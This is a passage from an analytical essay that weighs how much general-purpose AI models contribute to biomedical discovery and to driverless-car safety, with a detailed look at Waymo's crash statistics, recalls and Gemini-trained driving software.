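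General-purpose models have started to help with the experiments too. In December 2025, Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* reported OpenAI's first demonstration that GPT-5 could do the kind of laboratory work that might give AI a bigger role in research. Axios also noted that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics and physics, because biologists have to wait for real experiments.

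Anthropic's models have shown a similar trend on a purely computational task. New versions of Claude predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins more accurately than specialised networks did, according to Губайловский's Russian article *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками* (November 2026).

### Does a shortage of intelligence hold back cures?

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "virtual biologist" that would do everything human biologists do. It would choose experiments, run them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do, and invent new methods. Designing a molecule that sticks to a known target is a small part of what Amodei expects from AI.

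Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He doesn't expect a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them.

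Amodei's main evidence that cleverness is scarce is that a few people make most of the big discoveries, often several each. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei believes that hundreds of such ideas remain to be found, and that researchers could pursue most of them at the same time.

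In March 2026, Emilia Javorsky, a doctor who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, replied to this kind of forecast in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*. She argues that more intelligence would do little on its own because data, the complexity of biology and badly aligned incentives hold medicine back. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has hardly risen. Five-year survival for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, was about 20% when he fell ill in 2011 and 21.9% when she wrote the essay.

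Javorsky is enthusiastic about AI in medicine, but she credits the progress so far to models that scientists built from carefully prepared data, each for one problem. "It's not ChatGPT that is unlocking that progress," she said in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology. She also objects to where the money goes. Private markets planned to spend about $540 billion on building towards superintelligence in 2026, 75 times the 2025 budget of the US National Cancer Institute.

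Amodei's company sells general-purpose models and Javorsky's institute campaigns for limits on them, so both have an interest in the answer. Their arguments also concern different steps.

#### Finding the idea

CRISPR supports Amodei over Javorsky less than it first seems to, because much of the 25-year wait was for data. The idea of editing genes with CRISPR required no new machine, so a cleverer reader of the literature might have had it sooner. But biologists worked out what CRISPR was for in 2005 by noticing that parts of it matched the DNA of viruses, which they could not have done without databases of virus sequences.

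Researchers published the CRISPR editing method in 2012, and the first treatment based on it won approval in Britain 11 years later, in late 2023. If an AI had found the method earlier, the treatment would have come sooner, but developing it would still have taken most of those 11 years.

Javorsky's figures on knowledge and drug approvals are weaker than they look. The number of published papers is a poor measure of insight, and flat approvals could also mean that the easy drugs have been found and each new one takes more thought. Her better argument is that there are already more scientists than laboratories can equip. If trained people are waiting for bench space, millions of virtual biologists would have to wait too. Amodei might answer that the virtual biologists would choose better experiments, and some gain from that is plausible because biologists waste a lot of work on badly chosen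 ones.

#### Getting the data

Javorsky writes that AI does well where problems have clear rules or plenty of data, and that biology has neither. AlphaFold shows that data can be enough, since nobody wrote down the laws of folding for it. But the Protein Data Bank, which it learned from, is unusual. Transformer points out that there is no "Cancer Data Bank", and that cancer is more than 200 diseases involving many kinds of cell. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cell change. Old laboratory records are also messy and often leave out things that nobody thought important at the time.

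Companies can fill some gaps by running thousands of standard experiments with robots. But Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotechnology company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with much laboratory work, which needs constant small judgements. Automation also can't speed up experiments that have to wait for mice to age.

Ricks has a cheaper plan, which is to build more narrow models like AlphaFold, each for one prediction problem. He said that language models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they learn from human language, but that was months before OpenAI's protein results, and it is less true now. If predicting shapes is a thousandth of the problem, as he estimates, his plan would also require hundreds more archives as good as the Protein Data Bank, and few exist. The best argument for using a general-purpose model on the problems that narrow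 models can't solve for lack of data is that it can reason from limited evidence, as a human scientist does.

#### Proving that a drug works

Amodei accepts that trials are slow but attributes much of the delay to drugs that don't work very well. Most new cancer drugs add a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to distinguish so small a benefit from chance. Drugs that work very well get through trials faster, as the covid vaccines did when regulators cleared them in nine months.

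The statistics support him on trial size. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Insilico's trial could then have enrolled about 36 people instead of 320, although regulators would want more to check safety. Those 36 would still have to take the drug for a year, because the trial measures decline over that period. The vaccine trials finished quickly partly because covid was spreading fast enough for infections to accumulate within weeks. Trials for most cancers take far longer to show whether a drug works.

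Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, objects to Amodei that making a drug more likely to work doesn't shorten the wait to prove that it does. She is right about any single drug, but better candidates could still increase the number of good drugs per year. Suppose that one in ten drugs entering trials succeeds, and better targets raise that to three in ten. The same trials, running no faster, would produce three times as many medicines. Someone with a terminal illness today would gain little, since the wait for each drug stays the same, but people who fall ill in twenty years might gain a great deal.

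Researchers could shorten the wait if regulators accepted an early sign, such as the level of some substance in the blood, in place of survival. Powerful AI might help find signs that reliably predict who will live. But it would have to learn them from trials that followed patients long enough to see who survived, and those trials would be no faster than today's.

Amodei wrote on Twitter in 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". The results so far, AlphaFold and a drug in phase III, came from specialised models, and Amodei himself calls AlphaFold "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". He rightly cites it as proof that AI can beat human experts at biology, but it also shows that developers did this without a virtual biologist.

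## How much safer are driverless cars, and when did the gains appear?

Crashes are frequent and easy to count, so researchers can measure a gain in road safety much sooner than they can learn whether a new drug saves lives. Nearly all the evidence on driverless cars concerns Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities. Nobody sits in the driver's seat, but staff can advise the software remotely in unusual situations.

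### An independent count

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the crashes of driverless Waymo cars in four cities between July 2021 and December 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas.

Driverless car companies and human drivers report crashes very differently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, made the companies report almost any contact, even when a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, usually $1,000, and they often don't report even those. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's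 *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Teoh and two colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, leaving aside the cost of the car's exposed sensors. Of 736 crashes from all companies, they judged 159 reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo cars were in 89 of these, and in 64 of those the Waymo had no human driver.

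Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 49.96 million driverless miles in this period, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. (A collision between two human drivers counts twice because both drivers' miles count too.) Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower. Because 64 is a small number of crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% lower.

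| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result means very little because it rests on only two crashes. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The San Francisco result rests on more miles, but the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. People crash more often on dense city streets, so the 35% figure probably understates the gain.

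The researchers also removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data because Waymo carried no passengers on freeways in those years. Human drivers had 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways, and the study doesn't show how Waymo would have done there.

The result depends a good deal on which crashes the researchers chose to leave out. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 reported crashes in total, or 7.4 per million miles, which is well above the human rate. Comparing that figure with police records would be unfair, because most of the 372 were scrapes that nobody would have reported to the police. But a sceptic could reasonably wonder whether the researchers excluded too many crashes.

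Waymo's crash rate would match that of human drivers only if 139 of the 308 excluded crashes had been serious enough to report. Police involvement is a rough check on the exclusions. The companies' filings mentioned police in 68% of the crashes that the researchers judged clearly reportable and 16% of those they judged too minor. If 16% of the 308 should have counted, Waymo's rate would still be 44% lower than the human rate.

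Waymo's cars rarely cause the crashes they are in. The researchers thought the Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more, and in 28 it was stopped beforehand. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. The study found no reduction in crashes with cyclists, but it included only three.

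### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison and updates it every few months. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board, in the same four areas and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that difference comes to 841 injury crashes.

Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death were 95% rarer, with about 3 compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened were 82% rarer. In a September 2026 post, Waymo described the 841 avoided crashes as "at least 841 people" who had avoided injury, assuming that each crash would have hurt at least one person. The 841 is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the human benchmark.

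To estimate human crash rates, Waymo's researchers divide the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They count only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. They raise the injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. They don't adjust the rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer. They also give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most.

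The choice of human benchmark can change the result a lot. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27 for the wider urban area. Unreported crashes explain a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining difference presumably comes from where in the region each group measured. Waymo therefore reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, whereas the figures from Teoh and colleagues show a 76% reduction.

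The two methods give similar results across all cities. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, and Waymo reports 82%. Waymo counts more injuries for both its own cars and human drivers because it includes any alleged injury and corrects for unreported human crashes. The 81% figure leaves out seven Waymo crashes with no recorded injury severity. If all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would be 72%.

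### What the comparison misses

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. It is the right comparison for asking what happens when robotaxis replace the present mix of traffic, but it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people in recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. People crash more late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

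Robotaxis often drive empty on the way to a passenger or a charger, and an empty car has no one inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars. Counting only driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity.

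Waymo's best answer is that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. The 68% reduction that IIHS found in all reportable crashes also depends much less on who was inside. Empty miles could also do harm by adding traffic. But if the crash rate is 68% lower, a robotaxi would have to drive about three times as far per trip as the car it replaced before crashes increased.

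Driverless cars have not driven enough miles to show how many deaths they prevent. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on these roads. At that rate they would have had about one in Waymo's first 50 million miles, so the fact that Waymo had none is only weak evidence that its cars are safer. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six. If Waymo had been in two, there would still be about a 6% chance of a number that low even if its cars were no safer than human drivers. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category because, it says, it has not driven enough miles.

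Simulation partly fills the gap. Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was simulating its own product, but the results are consistent with the fall in serious injuries.

### When the gains appeared

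If a general-purpose model had produced these gains, Waymo's injury rate should have been close to the human rate before engineers used such a model and lower afterwards. Waymo has published its crash rates at several mileages, and its announcements give rough dates for changes in the software.

In December 2023, Waymo reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles (Waymo, 2023). The journal version put the figure at 80%, according to Jang. Google announced its first Gemini model in December 2023 too, so Gemini almost certainly did not contribute to those results.

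In October 2024, Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, spoke of "an opportunity to build" a Waymo Foundation Model, a large model for driving (Waymo, 2024). The same month, Waymo (2024) presented a Gemini-based driving model called EMMA as research. EMMA could not use the car's laser and radar sensors or reason about long stretches of video, so it was not ready to drive on its own. By December 2025, Waymo (2025) described a foundation model with two main parts, one of them a vision-language model "trained using Gemini".

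| Rider-only miles | Driving up to | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | What Waymo had said about its software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 2023 | 80% (85% in the first announcement) | No mention of a model trained with Gemini |
| 50 million | December 2024 | 81% (IIHS figure) | A Gemini-based model exists as research |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 82% | One part of the driving model is trained using Gemini |
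| 220 million | March 2026 | 82% | The same |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 82% | The same |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles, only a little more than the IIHS study. It splits crashes into 11 types and finds the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Airbag crashes followed the same flat trend as injuries. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that Waymo's cars had 13 airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of 2024, 83% fewer than the 78 human drivers would have had.

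The large reduction therefore came before Waymo described any Gemini-trained part of its system, and it has hardly changed since. This is good evidence that engineers could make cars much safer than human drivers without a frontier general-purpose model.

Each of Waymo's figures pools all the miles driven so far, which could hide a recent improvement. Subtracting the December 2025 totals from the June 2026 totals isolates roughly the newest 100 million miles. Over those miles, Waymo's cars had about 61 injury crashes, or 0.61 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. That is 83% below the benchmark, compared with 82% before. A difference of that size could easily be chance. The June totals also include Atlanta, which the December totals left out, and use a somewhat different benchmark for San Francisco.

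For serious-injury crashes in the latest 100 million miles, the same subtraction gives about 20 expected and none recorded by Waymo. That zero may not mean the cars became safer, because they had only about three such crashes in the first 170 million miles. At that rate, they would have had none in the next 100 million about 17% of the time. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this count until it has the police report, and the most recent reports are the most likely to be missing.

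The IIHS data contain one sign of improvement. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 57% below the human rate in 2023 and 71% below it in 2024. For injury crashes, the reduction grew from 58% to 87%, but these figures are based on only six crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024. If the improvement was real, it happened at least a year before Waymo described the Gemini-trained part, although Waymo's researchers were already working with Gemini in 2024.

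Waymo's software may have improved even though the table shows a constant advantage over human drivers, because its cars moved into harder conditions over these years. By March 2026 they were serving airports and had a full set of results in Atlanta, where the road layout and traffic are different, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). A Gemini-trained part could have contributed to any improvement. Waymo may never have published when that part entered the cars, so some of the 2025 miles may have involved it.

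Better software may also have little left to fix. By June 2026, nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo cars were rear-end collisions. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only about an eighth as often as human drivers did. A stronger model can't do much to prevent another driver from hitting a car stopped at a red light.

A defender of frontier models could fairly object that the crash rate per mile is the wrong measure because it leaves out how much the cars drive. Waymo's cars drove 9 million miles in 2023 and now drive more than 4 million a week, and more than a third of the 841 avoided injury crashes date from the first half of 2026. If a general-purpose model helped Waymo's engineers open new cities sooner, it prevented injuries even though the reduction per mile stayed at 82%. The crash data can't show whether this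 happened, because the timing of expansion also depends on money, permits and the supply of cars.

### Failures that the crash rates miss

Some of Waymo's worst mistakes caused no collision, so they barely affect the figures above. In Atlanta and Austin, its cars drove past stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, which meant updating the software in every car. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

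In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States.

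Waymo issued two recalls that month, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerns the closed freeway lanes. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt in those incidents and that it was still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's signals before something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall by 6 November.

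Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the 82% excludes the freeway incidents and any freeway crashes. When the service expanded to freeways, passengers were relying on a safety record from a different kind of road. Because every car runs the same software, a fault such as misreading a closed lane can put thousands of cars at risk, where a human driver's mistake would involve only that driver's car. A successful update also corrects every car.

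These mistakes involve rare or confusing situations, which Waymo says the Gemini-trained part is meant to help with. They continued for most of a year after Waymo described that part. The cars might have done worse without it, but it has evidently not solved the problem.

Waymo's cars have also hurt people. In January 2026 one struck a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and two federal agencies are investigating. Other companies have had worse crashes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies' programmes have since ended.

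### Other companies

Waymo is the only company that releases its driverless mileage in full. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compiled reports to state regulators and found about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise, from its early service in San Francisco, and a million for Waymo. Those totals are too small to show much about safety. Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries in Waymo's first million miles (*Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*). At the human rate in the IIHS data, about one or two injury crashes would be normal over that distance, so an ordinary driver might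 also have had none.

Jang was able to include every company by comparing the kinds of crashes cars have instead of the number per mile. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, and the same was probably true of crashes in which one car turns across another's path. With Waymo left out, the remaining companies' cars were still the striking vehicle in serious rear-end collisions about a seventh as often as human drivers, but this estimate is based on so few crashes that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly half. It also doesn't measure how often those companies' cars crash.

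## What do general-purpose models add to the software of a driverless car?

Waymo's cars already had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers before the company described any part of their software as trained with Gemini, and the gap has hardly changed since. A general-purpose model could still matter in situations too rare to affect the overall crash rate. Waymo has described its design in enough detail to show where it uses Gemini, and its researchers have published two studies relevant to how much Gemini adds.

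### How the software would handle a burning car

Suppose a vehicle is on fire in the road ahead and the lane beside it is empty. Waymo uses a similar case in its December 2025 account of the software to explain what the Gemini-trained part does. The roles of the other parts in this example are inferred from their general descriptions.

The sensor fusion encoder reacts fastest. It combines camera images with readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which tracks speed and works through rain and fog. It outputs a list of the objects around the car, with each object's position and a set of numbers describing it. In early self-driving systems, programmers decided what to record about an object, such as whether a car had its turn signal on. Waymo's encoder learns in training which details are useful, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving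 systems are more similar than people think*. In the example, it would find a stationary vehicle and a clear lane next to it, and on that information alone the car could drive past.

The vision-language model works more slowly and uses the camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini, then trained it further on Waymo's driving data. Probably few Waymo cars have encountered a burning vehicle, but Gemini was trained on a wide range of material in which fires are common. The model can therefore recognise the fire and send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

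Both outputs go to the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and plans a path for the car. Here it might predict that the driver in front is about to reverse, and plan to stop, wait and then turn.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a separate validation layer tests each planned path against the laws of physics and traffic, and blocks any path that risks a collision. It would reject a turn in front of an oncoming lorry, but it might well accept a path straight past the fire, because the lane is clear and legal to use. If so, the decision to stay away from the fire depends on the vision-language model.

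Waymo trains the encoder, the vision-language model and the decoder together. Understanding AI explains that training compares the decoder's choice with what happened in a real recording, then passes the error back through the decoder to the other two parts. Those two parts gradually learn to supply whatever helps the decoder choose well. Engineers can still test each part separately, for instance by checking whether the encoder found every object in a scene whose contents they already know.

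Waymo has also added a Gemini voice assistant to its newer Ojai cars, separate from the Gemini-trained part of the driving software. The assistant can change the music or the cabin temperature and pass on a request to pull over. It cannot steer the car, choose the route or see the real-time driving data, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*.

### Fitting a large model into a car

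A car that had to wait for an answer from a data centre would be dangerous, so Waymo's driving software runs entirely on board and makes decisions within milliseconds. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes the on-board computer, whose Waymo-designed chips alone can perform more than 1,000 trillion operations per second. Its two halves normally share the work, and if one fails, the other takes over.

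Even this computer is too small to run Waymo's best models, so the company distils each large "teacher" model into a much smaller "student". A teacher can provide better training data than recordings of real driving, because a recording contains only the path the driver took, while a teacher can show which other paths would have been nearly as good. The student, which runs in the car, has the same structure as the teacher, with smaller versions of its parts.

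Waymo makes two other teacher-student pairs from the same foundation model. One simulates traffic, and the other, the "Critic", searches driving records for mistakes and near misses. When the Critic finds one, engineers generate a better response, train the driving model on it and test the new version in simulation before releasing it to the cars. The company used to rely on recordings of human drivers for this work, but its driverless miles now far exceed its human-driven ones.

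Gemini thus contributes to the driving indirectly, by helping to train a large vision-language model that in turn helped train a small one. Waymo doesn't name the version of Gemini in its accounts, so it is unclear whether the company used a frontier model.

### Why Gemini does not drive the car

Waymo writes that vision-language models are good at high-level reasoning but "too slow for real-time control", and that their spatial understanding is too weak for them to work alone. A model like Gemini produces its answer one piece at a time, so longer answers take longer, and nobody can be sure in advance how long. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, something appears from behind a parked car. Understanding AI adds that these models may misjudge where an object is, miss it or report one that isn't there.

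*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Waymo model that turns camera images directly into a driving plan. Waymo's researchers started from Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, the smallest model in Google's first Gemini family, and trained it further on driving records. The model receives the images along with text that contains an instruction such as "go straight" and the car's recent positions. It answers in text with a list of coordinates for the car to follow over the next few seconds.

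This setup allowed a direct test of what general training adds, which is rare in this field. The researchers trained one copy of EMMA starting from Gemini and another starting from random numbers, with no prior training. They tested both on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short driving scenes, by measuring the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. The error was 0.32 metres for the copy that started from Gemini and 0.37 metres for the other, so general training removed about 14% of the error. Also training the Gemini copy on Waymo's own driving data reduced the error to 0.29 metres.

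The 14% may overstate what Gemini would add for a company like Waymo. The nuScenes training set covers only about six hours of driving, and a model trained on so little data gains a lot from almost any earlier training. Hwang and colleagues did not report how a randomly started EMMA performs after training on Waymo's 203,000 hours. The test is also easy. Ego-MLP, a very simple network that relies on the car's own recent motion, beat the randomly started EMMA with an error of 0.35 metres.

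A harder test asked for predictions five seconds ahead and compared EMMA with two specialised models, MotionLM and Wayformer.

| Model | Error on five-second predictions (metres) |
|---|---|
| MotionLM | 0.70 |
| Wayformer | 0.63 |
| EMMA, from Gemini | 0.68 |
| EMMA, from Gemini, with Waymo's large driving dataset | 0.61 |
| The same, with written reasoning | 0.54 |

EMMA did worse than Wayformer until it had been trained on Waymo's own data. It was at a disadvantage because it used only cameras, while at least one of the other models, MotionLM, received road maps and object positions prepared with help from people and lidar. A version of EMMA built on PaLI-X, another Google vision-language model, did worse than the Gemini version at this range, both with and without Waymo's dataset.

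The last row is the best evidence in the paper for the value of language models. Before planning a path, EMMA wrote a short rationale that named the important objects nearby, described what they were doing and chose an action such as braking. Writing the rationale cut the five-second error by a further 11%. On Waymo's internal data, the gain was 6.7%. Most of it came from naming the objects and the action, while describing the weather and the road made no difference. Gemini, a general-purpose model, also wrote the descriptions of scenes and road users in the training examples for this reasoning.

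EMMA also handled some things that its driving data did not label, such as a squirrel that it slowed down for. Such examples suggest that broad knowledge carries over to driving, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often EMMA would get such scenes wrong. In another scene, EMMA missed a distant oncoming car in one frame while planning to edge to the left, then detected it in the next.

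EMMA could process no more than four frames at a time, and it was slow. A faster version produced three plans per second, so a car at 30 miles per hour would travel about 4.5 metres between plans. To make EMMA this fast, the researchers had to remove the written reasoning, which had given one of the clearest gains. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single model of this kind makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo's current design keeps the reasoning model but leaves split-second decisions to the faster encoder.

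### Simulating what the cars have never seen

Waymo also uses a general-purpose model for simulation. In early 2026 it presented the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Most developers train their driving simulators only on recordings from their own cars, so the simulators have little information about events those cars never encountered. Wayve, a British company, for example, trained its GAIA-1 simulator on 4,700 hours of driving.

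Waymo's version can simulate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road. Waymo's engineers trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as pictures, since the driving software needs both. They can change the weather with a written instruction, add other vehicles or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene the software can drive through. They can also simulate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way. Older methods reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D, and the picture breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route.

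The simulator could be more valuable than the Gemini-trained part of the car's software because its speed matters much less. A scene that takes a minute to generate is no use to a car in traffic but may be fine for training overnight. Waymo has also built a variant for long scenes that needs less computing power. However, the announcement gives no measurement of whether cars drive better after training in these scenes. A simulated elephant is useful for training only if it moves roughly as a real one would, and there are few recordings from Waymo's cars to check it against.

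The simulator came too late to explain the fall in crashes, which began in 2024 or earlier. Waymo had been testing its software in simulation for years by then.

### The scaling study

Frontier language models have improved largely because companies trained bigger models on more data with more computation. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this approach also works for driving. Their models had no general training, so the study measures how scale affects a purely specialised system.

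The Waymo team used recordings of 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They cut the recordings into examples of sixteen seconds. From the first five seconds, a model had to predict how up to eight road users, including the Waymo car, would move in the next eleven. It predicted a series of small movements, much as a language model predicts a series of words. The models received a compact description of the scene instead of camera images, with the road layout, the traffic lights, and the position, size and speed of everything that moved.

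The researchers trained 84 models, from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, under seven computation budgets. Under a fixed budget, a larger model can be trained on fewer examples, so an intermediate size works best. They found that with ten times the computation, the best model had about four times as many parameters and learned from nearly three times as many examples.

Predictions improved steadily as the training budget grew. But better predictions don't always make a better driver, because a small mistake can put the car in a position that no human driver would have been in, which can lead to further mistakes. The team therefore gave each model a route and let it drive in 30-second simulations, choosing a new action every tenth of a second. A run counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or got much further or less far along the route than the human driver had. Failures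 also fell as the training budget grew.

This measure is only partly about safety, because a model fails the test whether it hits a cyclist or waits too long at a junction, and the paper reports both kinds of failure together. The simulated drivers came from models and recordings, so the result is weaker evidence than crashes per mile on real roads.

The best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same amount of computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language and more spatial reasoning. Driving records are also repetitive, since cars mostly go straight, so a model needs many of them to see enough unusual events. The smaller size helps Waymo because a small model is quick enough to run in the car. Even the largest training runs for the driving models used roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/200,000 of Aguirre's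 figure for GPT-4.

The gains also showed signs of levelling off. The researchers fitted the prediction error, L, to the training computation, C, with the formula L = aCᵇ + c. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks towards zero as C grows, leaving an error of c that extra computation cannot remove. The formula fitted the results much better with c than without it.

Some minimum error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict for certain whether a driver will turn left or right. But the researchers suspect that much of it comes from their own setup. The dataset was limited, many examples overlapped, and the description of each scene left out a lot. For example, a burning car would have been described only as a stationary box. The models could have learned to avoid it only from how other drivers behaved around it, and more computation would not have supplied the missing fact that it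 was on fire.

More driving data could still help. Models that the researchers trained only on the movements of other road users, as observed by Waymo's cars, could predict the Waymo car's own path reasonably well. Ten miles of observing others improved the models as much as two or three miles of demonstration by a safety driver. EMMA's predictions were also still improving when its developers had used all 24 million of their training examples.

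In this study, small specialised models improved when they were trained with more driving data and more computation. That is good evidence that ordinary driving can keep improving without a frontier general-purpose model. The study didn't test whether general training would have improved the models further. Its scene descriptions left out most of what a vision-language model is good at recognising, so it could hardly have shown such a benefit.

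### The bet on a single model

Several rivals think Waymo's design is more complicated than it needs to be. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Their supporters cite what AI researchers call the Bitter Lesson, the observation that simple designs trained at large scale tend to beat designs that rely on human expertise.

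A few years ago Tesla dropped its older software, which had been built by hand from separate parts. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the separate parts had been easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". A programmer who writes a rule for passing a parked lorry, for example, has to decide how much passenger discomfort to accept to avoid a delay. A neural network can learn such trade-offs from examples of human driving.

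Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate, and that a car cannot "hit refresh" after a mistake. It is also hard to prove a system safe when nobody can tell why it chose a path. Waymo has an interest in this argument, since the standards it wants regulators to adopt favour a company with lidar, detailed maps and a long record. Axios thinks rapid progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

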